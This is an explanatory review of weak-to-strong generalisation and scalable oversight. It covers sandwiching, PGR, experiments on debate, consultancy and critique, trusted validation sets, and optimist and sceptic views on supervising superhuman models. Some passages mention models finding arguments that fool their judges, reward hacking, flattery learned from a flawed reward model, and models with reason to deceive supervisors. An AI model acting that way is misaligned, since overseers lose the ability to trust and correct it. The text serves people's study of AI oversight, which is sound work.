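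A more practical version of the experiment would be based on *sandwiching*, a way of testing oversight in which non-experts supervise a model and experts assess the result. The non-experts would label the training data, a strong model would learn from their labels, and the experts would supply the reference labels. PGR would then measure how well the strong model corrected the non-experts' mistakes.

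Pretraining data also contains human-level answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones. A superhuman model may instead acquire its most important knowledge through reinforcement learning, without ever seeing anyone demonstrate it. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to draw out, so this difference also makes current PGRs look too good.

The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students recovered about half of the gap even though their pretraining used no classification labels. But people can easily see what is in a photograph, so the experiment provides little evidence about judgements that people can't make. Chess would allow a stricter test. A model could learn by playing against itself until it was stronger than any person, then train on moves that club players had labelled good or bad. A chess engine could supply the reference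 labels.

Human supervisors also have advantages that most experiments leave out. They can say which cases they are unsure about, write down what they mean by "safe", and spend longer on difficult examples. The experiments may therefore underestimate what a careful team of people could achieve.

### What to do about subtle preferences

Whether developers can leave a subtle judgement to the student depends on why their labels are wrong.

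| Labels | Example | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, but right more often than not for every type of pair | Which of two explanations is clearer | Rely on the student to average out the errors |
| Consistently wrong when a particular cue appears | A polite reply that hides a slight | Improve the labels before training |
| Divided even among well-informed people | A brisk reply or a detailed one | Ask the user, or have the model predict how opinion divides |

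Developers could tell these cases apart by having people relabel a sample of pairs with more time, more context and an explanation of what each reply implies. If the new labels mostly match the old majority label for each pair, the original errors were probably random. If people change their minds in the same direction, they missed something the first time. If they still disagree with each other, there may be no single correct answer.

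The second case is the most dangerous to leave to generalisation. A large model may recognise a hidden slight, as the strongest models usually did in the test built from *Empresses in the Palace*. But if the labels consistently reward the slight, the student has to go against them to give the right answer, whereas in the first case it only has to ignore noise.

In the third case, a majority vote can still serve as the reference label, but PGR then measures how well the student recovers the majority's preferences. A student could raise its score by learning to ignore a large minority. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgements among the tasks that most need better oversight, because these judgements have no ground truth, but their experiments didn't cover them.

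### Improving the labels

*Scalable oversight* covers methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge reliably unaided. These include debate, described earlier, and *critique*, in which a model points out flaws in an answer. Another method, *decomposition*, divides a difficult task into parts that people can check, then combines their verdicts. All of these rely on the structure of the problem, for example on an answer being easier to check than to produce. A mathematical proof can be checked step by step, but this may not work for a condescending remark, because each sentence can be harmless on its own.

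Developers can also improve human judgement more directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests training judges, requiring AI agents to point out their important decisions, and using structured or adversarial review. It says these measures are probably not enough, because human judgement is limited however well it is organised.

A strong model that helps a judge may argue persuasively for the wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one model. Judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when that model had chosen the right answer, but much worse when it had chosen the wrong one. Developers wouldn't know in advance which case they were in, so debate's protection against a wrong adviser is worth doing slightly worse when the adviser is right.

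Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that an opponent doesn't always help the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models, and made no detectable difference in the other two.

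Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. Developers could still check for these conditions before relying on a critic, though they would need some problems with known answers.

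Judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions, which is useful for training reward models. Their false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. In reinforcement learning, however, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could compensate for a weaker judge. The two results are compatible because a model in training has many opportunities to find arguments that fool its judge.

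Fewer experiments have used human judges. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help, 76% with one model advising them and 88% after a debate between two. But only the debaters could read the stories, so part of the benefit came from the passages they quoted. Overseers of a superhuman model might instead have all the evidence and still not understand it.

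Debate may also fail when an argument contains an error that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate, a problem known as *obfuscated arguments*. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate, argues that later experiments have been too underpowered to detect this problem. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to expose it.

### Training a student on better labels

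Developers can combine scalable oversight, which makes the labels more accurate, with weak-to-strong training, which is meant to make the student more accurate than its labels. Suppose an unaided supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and a student recovers half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. The unaided supervisor's student then scores 75%. If debate raises the supervisor's score to 70%, the student scores 80%.

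PGR depends on the baseline. It is still 10/20 = 0.5 relative to the aided supervisor, which shows how much the student improved on the labels it was trained on. To measure the benefit of the whole procedure, the baseline should be the unaided supervisor, which raises PGR to 20/30 = 0.67.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early attempt to combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong training. Two auxiliary models debated whether each answer to a science question was correct, and the weak model read their final arguments before labelling the answer for the student.

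Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debate to train the supervisor. Two copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argued for opposite answers to each question over three turns. They then trained four seven-billion-parameter Qwen supervisors on reference labels, with a debate transcript added to each question. Each supervisor had transcripts from different debates. They averaged the supervisors' predictions to get the labels for the 14-billion-parameter student. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, PGR measured from a supervisor trained without debate.

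| Dataset | Supervisor | Student, naive finetuning | Student, debate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% (44%) | 92.6% (76%) | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 86.0% | 88.0% (51%) | 88.7% (69%) | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% (30%) | 88.8% (57%) | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% (35%) | 50.2% (70%) | 50.8% |

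Debate added 1.1 points on SciQ and 0.6 or 0.7 on the other datasets, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose sharply because the gaps were small. We can learn almost nothing from the preference result, because even the ceiling performance was close to chance.

Averaging several supervisors was essential. With a single supervisor that had read one debate per question, the student did at most 0.2 points better than with naive finetuning. Four supervisors that had read the same transcripts did little better than one, so the gain came mainly from combining different debates. But the study didn't include an average of several supervisors trained without debates, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from debate itself.

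Other methods of assistance worked less well. When a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, or for the answer the weak model had rejected, students did about as well as with naive finetuning. Debates of more than three turns lowered accuracy, because the Qwen debaters struggled to follow long transcripts.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model writes critiques instead of labels. The strong model improved both when it used the critiques to revise its answers and when it trained on what it had learned from them. A weak supervisor may therefore be able to help without solving or judging the whole task. Critiques could suit subtle preferences, since a person may notice that one sentence sounds patronising without being sure which reply is better overall.

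### Checking a student without reference labels

A developer without reference labels can't calculate PGR. They can't measure the student's accuracy, and they can't train a ceiling model to compare it with, because that takes a large set of reference labels. Weak labels are not an adequate substitute, since a developer can't always use them to tell even which of two supervisors is better.

The most direct remedy is a *trusted validation set*, a small sample that experts have labelled carefully. Developers need fewer of these labels if experts label only the questions on which student and supervisor disagree. If the two models give different answers on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, experts need to judge only those 200 to find out which model is more accurate, because on the other 800 the models are either both right or both wrong.

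If the experts side with the student 125 times and with the supervisor 75 times, the student is 5 points more accurate, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Labelling 200 randomly chosen questions instead would give a standard error of about 3.1 points. The method doesn't show how accurate either model is, because the mistakes they share are among the 800 questions that nobody checked. Estimating each model's accuracy requires a separate random sample.

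Checking a random sample can miss rare failures. If experts check 200 answers and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.5%. As the earlier example of flattery showed, an even rarer fault in a reward model can ruin an assistant.

The greater limitation is that experts can only label questions they can settle. A student might be accurate on all of those and fail on the harder ones. *Super(ficial)-alignment*, the study of conflicting goals mentioned earlier, found a similar problem when a second goal conflicted with harmlessness. Some of the students' new mistakes fell on examples that the students could have judged correctly but their supervisors couldn't, and the problem got worse as the gap between the models widened. A supervisor would miss these mistakes whatever their cause. They don't show that the students were trying to avoid detection,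 since the weak labels also gave the students the least guidance on those examples.

Developers could look for warning signs by training a student model on labels from novices and testing it on increasingly difficult questions that experts can still answer. If the student's lead over the novices shrinks steadily, developers should expect it to shrink further on questions that experts cannot answer. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can reliably extrapolate such errors, or estimate them without any labels.

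Burns and colleagues also propose three signs of success that don't require reference labels. The student should disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, it should need little change to learn the concept, and its answers should be consistent. Each sign has a weakness. Without reference labels, developers can see that a student disagrees but not whether it is right. A model that already predicts people well might also need little change to imitate its labellers.

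A reward model that scores each reply separately will pass some consistency checks whatever it has learned. Swapping the order of the replies can't change its preference, and it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. More informative tests involve rewording the replies without changing their meaning, or asking about the same fact in several ways. If a student model fails one of these tests, at least one of its answers is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that its answers are right, because it could be consistently wrong.

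Consistency checks are therefore best for rejecting bad students. To accept a student, developers need trusted labels and some reason to expect its judgement to extend to cases they can't check. Burns and colleagues argue that high-stakes use would require a thorough understanding of when and why a method works, because strong benchmark results wouldn't justify enough trust.

### Optimists and sceptics

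*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the optimistic view of weak-to-strong generalisation as a virtuous circle. A weak system supervises a stronger one, and the stronger one makes people more competent. They then improve the weak systems that supervise the next model. No human would have to judge superhuman work unaided. However, as with bootstrapping, each generation could pass on its systematic mistakes.

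Some researchers expect progress on supervision to help for a while but not indefinitely. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to an interview, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

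Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, debated scalable oversight in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky says that aligning superhuman AI is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Part of the dispute is about how far ahead of its overseers a model will be when developers first rely on it for alignment research. If it is only slightly ahead, people can still check much of its work, and a student that corrects half of their mistakes would be valuable. If it is far ahead, its performance on the work people can check may not predict its performance on the rest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes a similar distinction between faults that benchmarks can measure, which its AI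 agents worked on, and problems such as scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors pass undetected.

Optimists and sceptics also weigh errors differently. Optimists can point out that students usually outperform their supervisors, and that an imperfect safety classifier is better than none. But a higher average is little help, sceptics can reply, if the remaining errors are the ones a capable model would exploit. The experiments are consistent with both points, since they measured average accuracy far more often than the worst failures.

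A sandwiching experiment could narrow the disagreement. If students of non-expert labellers corrected misconceptions that most of the labellers shared, the worry about imitation would weaken. If larger students repeated those misconceptions more faithfully than smaller ones, high PGRs with small-model supervisors would no longer be very reassuring. Neither result would show how a model with a reason to deceive its supervisors would behave.
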